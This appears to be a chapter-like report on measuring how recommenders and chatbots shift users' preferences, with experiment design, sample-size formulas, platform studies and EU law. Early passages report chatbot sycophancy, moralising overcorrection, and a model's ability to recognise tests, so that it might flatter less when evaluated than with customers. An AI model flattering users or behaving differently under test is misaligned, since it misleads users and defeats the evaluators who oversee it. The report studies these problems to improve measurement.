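User signals are still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue talking within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment.

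It found the user data noisy and used only two of these predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. A week is short, as YouTube's experience with watch time showed, and none of these figures measures whether people were glad of the extra conversation.

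Anthropic's researchers say human feedback is still central to training after the first stage, alongside artificial examples based on written principles. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined over successive generations of Claude but not disappeared, and that reducing it further won't be enough because users often invite the assistant to take over. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5, it found sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies were slightly more common. A developer who measures only flattery may therefore miss an overcorrection.

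The same assessment found that the model's internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Still, a chatbot that can recognise a sycophancy test might flatter less in the test than with customers, so it is worth checking the scores against real conversations.

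## Measuring a running system's influence on its users

Finding out whether a system changes its users requires a study of real people, because simulations can only show that the system would gain by changing them. An experimenter randomly assigns some people to the system and others to an alternative, and later asks both groups the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably caused the difference. Asking users whether they have changed isn't enough, because people don't always notice changes, and neither is comparing their preferences with last year's, because preferences also shift on their own.

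### Choosing the comparison group

The alternative determines what the experiment measures. A random selection of posts comes closest to no ranking, but many people would find it dull and leave, and those who stayed would no longer resemble the other group.

A chronological feed is easier for users to accept, and some platforms already offer one, but it differs from the usual feed in several ways at once. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that Facebook's chronological feed puts posts from every group a person has joined in one stream, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly. People like it less than the usual feed and spend less time on it. If their views differ from other users', the cause could be the order or quality of the posts, or the time spent elsewhere.

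A company deciding whether to launch a new version usually does best with a frozen ranking, in which a random group stays on the current version while others move to the new one. For a chatbot, that group would stay on the previous model. If engineers freeze only the ranking formula, the system keeps updating its profile of each user, and some of its influence may build up through those updates. Freezing the profiles too shows what the updates contribute, but the feed slowly goes stale. Neither kind of freeze shows how the old version had already affected people, so the experiment should include new users.

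### Asking away from the feed

It is better to survey people by email or through a survey company than inside the app, where they would answer just after seeing what the system chose for them. The wording and answer options should be the same each time. The survey should include a few preferences that the system could not plausibly change. If those differ between the groups too, the groups probably weren't comparable. Before the experiment starts, the team should also ask which changes people would welcome.

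A single survey at the end of an experiment can mislead. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated recommenders using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. At the end of the simulation, people who followed more recommendations had consumed a wider variety of things. But when the researchers held reliance on recommendations fixed and followed people over time, variety fell under every recommender they tried. Variety fell in much the same way whether people relied on recommendations a little or a lot, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't show how much of the fall the recommender caused. An experiment therefore needs both repeated surveys and a comparison group.

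How long to keep measuring depends on how quickly people adapt. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a changed ranking.

### How many people it takes

Researchers measure shifts in standard deviations so that they can compare different questions. A shift of 0.1 would move someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an experiment needs

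people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84/0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group. If d is 0.03, it gives about 17,400.

The 1,570 people needed in each group are those who answer the last survey. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 (22%) answered the last. At that rate, a team would have to start with about 7,100 people per group to finish with 1,570. The experiment also needs more people if the change doesn't reach everyone. If only half of a group ever sees a new feature, the average shift halves and the experiment needs four times as many people.

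Asking people the same questions at the start reduces the required sample. If their first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r at 0.8, a required sample of 1,570 falls to about 565.

### Separating a new preference from a new menu

Suppose that listeners on a new ranking play more jazz than the comparison group. They may like jazz more, but there are other explanations.

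| What may have changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The app offers more jazz | Let both groups choose from the same fixed list |
| Knowledge | Listeners have discovered a band they would always have liked | Play or describe every option to both groups first |
| Habit | They press play on the same jazz list every evening | Return both groups to the same feed and test again weeks later |
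| Preference | They want jazz more than they did | See whether a difference survives the other checks |

The checks are imperfect because some habits last for years and a short description can't replace months of listening. But a team that skips them will count almost any change in behaviour as a change in taste.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated exposure from knowledge on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site rated highest for that person and divided them at random into three sets. The site could recommend films from the first set. The researchers asked users how good they expected films in the first and second sets to be, which brought the second set to mind without recommending it. They left the third set alone.

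Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the untouched set, 1.4% of those they had only been asked about and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from users learning about films rather than changing their tastes. Some of the gap between 1.4% and 3.0% may also come from repeated exposure, because a site can display a recommendation more often than a survey can ask about a film.

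Companies can run such experiments on a scale that outsiders can't. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of everything else. Two groups of that size are enough to detect a shift of 0.004 standard deviations. But viewing records alone would show only that people watched more of what Netflix showed them.

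### Early null results from Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that the researchers recruited users with invitations at the top of their feeds, asked them to complete five surveys, and tracked their internet activity outside the platforms.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and found no detectable effect on attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*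 reports experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

These experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected any big, quick effects of the changes they tested. But the participants weren't typical. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, those on the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user. Participants had also been using ranked feeds before the experiment began, so any lasting effect of first being exposed to the algorithm had already happened.

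### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. A polling company surveyed the participants before and after.

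Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties didn't change. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these attitudes.

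Part of the reason is that users who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo those follows, so someone who turns it off may still see much of what it introduced.

The result for switching the algorithm on is less certain than the result for switching it off. By the formula above, the groups that switched the algorithm off or left it on, with about 1,900 people each, were large enough to detect a shift of 0.09. The groups used to test switching it on had about 600 people each, enough to detect only a shift of 0.16 reliably. The effect of 0.12 may well be real, but small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ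 from other users in ways that the surveys missed. The result also comes from X in 2023, when its algorithm favoured conservative posts.

### Changing feelings on purpose

Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 people saw on X. Seeing less of it made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale.

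Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic ones. A third replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts predicted to appeal to both parties. The last added news from 95 outlets.

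Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On the same 100-degree scale, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The alternative that added news reduced the hostility index most (0.044), followed by the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or support for political violence.

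The reduction in hostility is small, and because the experiment had ten main outcomes, it could be due to chance. Testing ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing has changed. Chance is a less likely explanation here because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The extension worked only on computers, so a platform that also changed its mobile feed might produce a larger effect.

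### The sleep campaign that kept people up

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received a reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

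About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Both differences outlasted the campaign. The table gives weekly figures, which the researchers calculated slightly differently.

| Week | Difference in total use | Difference in late-night use |
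|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 2.07% | 13.82% |
| 1 week later | 0.86% | 6.93% |
| 4 weeks later | 0.94% | 4.95% |
| 6 weeks later | 0.85% | 4.80% |
| 8 weeks later | No clear difference | 3.60% |

The differences in late-night use were well beyond chance in every week. The differences in total use were less certain, and some were significant only at the looser 10% level.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Before the campaign, the system seldom showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The campaign showed these people a celebrity, they responded, and the system used their responses to adjust their feeds. That adjustment remained after the campaign ended.

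The later feeds partly fit this account. Over the following eight weeks, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9% of its previous level and anime's by 2.5%, while books' fell by 2.4%. Categories that fans of celebrity videos already watched tended to gain most. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in nearly all categories, as they would if the system were choosing better videos within each one. The campaign had no detectable effect on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking did not cover, so a general increase in attachment to the app is a less likely explanation.

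Nobody observed the recommender learning, though, and some of the evidence fits less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, far less than the share of games. The system also accounts for the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received more games because night-time feeds contain more of them. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

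An experiment with four groups could answer the question. Two groups would receive the reminders and two would not. Within each pair, the system would learn from one group's responses that week and ignore the other's. If the reminders raised later night-time use by 6% when the system learned from the responses and by 1% when it didn't, the learning would account for 5 of the 6 percentage points.

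The researchers didn't measure well-being, so users may have been enjoying better videos or losing sleep they wanted. They also can't say whether anyone's tastes changed, because by their explanation the system discovered interests that people already had. But the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, and it increased that use instead. A team that tests a well-being feature should continue measuring after the feature ends. It should also keep responses to the feature, and to any survey shown in the feed, out of the training data unless it has decided that the system should learn from them.

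### What a null result leaves open

An experiment with 1,570 people per group has a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations, so if it finds no difference, the true shift could still be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.07. Suppose a feed moves people by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift is 0.03, which this experiment would almost certainly miss. After five years at the same rate, it would be 0.6. Nobody knows whether real drifts continue like this. Many probably level off, but an experiment lasting a few weeks can't show whether they do.

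Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. If a ranking rewards angry politicians and they become angrier, people in the comparison group hear them too, so both groups may change with no difference between them. Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate such network-wide effects. The sleep campaign had a similar problem, because both groups shared a recommender that could learn from either. Luo and colleagues expect this made their estimates too low.

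A platform can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns or language communities to one ranking, so that people mostly interact with others who have the same one. Because neighbours resemble each other, this multiplies the number of people needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and ρ at only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a study that needed 1,570 people per group would need about 17,250, or 18 towns per group. National politicians and global creators would still reach both groups.

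### A shift is not yet manipulation

Under the strict working definition, manipulation requires incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A randomised experiment shows that the system caused a shift, but that isn't evidence about any of these except perhaps harm. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, was designed to change how people felt about their political opponents, and participants agreed to take part but didn't know which ranking they had. Most people would still hesitate to call the result manipulation, because feeling less hostile to the other party doesn't seem to have harmed anyone.

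The shift on X raises the opposite difficulty. Some people may have encountered good arguments they hadn't heard before, while others may have absorbed the slant of the activists the algorithm promoted. To tell these apart, a team would need to know what people saw, whether it was accurate, and whether they had wanted their feed to influence their politics. It would also need to examine the system's objective to see whether training rewarded the change.

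### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, children and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider the recommender's design. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and must submit to independent audits. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which gives researchers a possible comparison group. The Act doesn't require randomised experiments or a measure of preference change, so a company can comply without running the tests described here.

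Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only an effect. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An experiment could help show distortion, but a regulator would also need evidence of the technique and the harm.

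Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to the largest platforms' non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and keep the data secure. Access could let them examine the results of a platform's own experiments, but it doesn't let them assign anyone to a different feed. For that they still need the platform's cooperation, a setting that users can change or a browser extension. The platform controls any experiment it cooperates on, a setting offers only existing feeds, and an extension usually doesn't cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

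### Findings that should stop a launch

A team should decide before the experiment which results would stop a launch, because it is easy to find an innocent explanation for an unwelcome shift afterwards. These belong on the list:

- Given the same options and information, people on the new ranking choose differently from the comparison group, in a way they had said beforehand they didn't want.
- An unwanted shift grows from one survey to the next, or remains after people return to the old ranking.
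- The average barely moves, but a vulnerable group, such as children or people in crisis, changes for the worse.
- A feature meant to reduce use increases it, or continues to affect use after the team has switched it off.
- People on the new ranking quit or stop answering surveys much more often than the comparison group.
- The experiment finds no significant shift, but its margin of error includes shifts that the team had called unacceptable.
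- The launch would move everyone to the new system and leave no comparison group for detecting slower changes.
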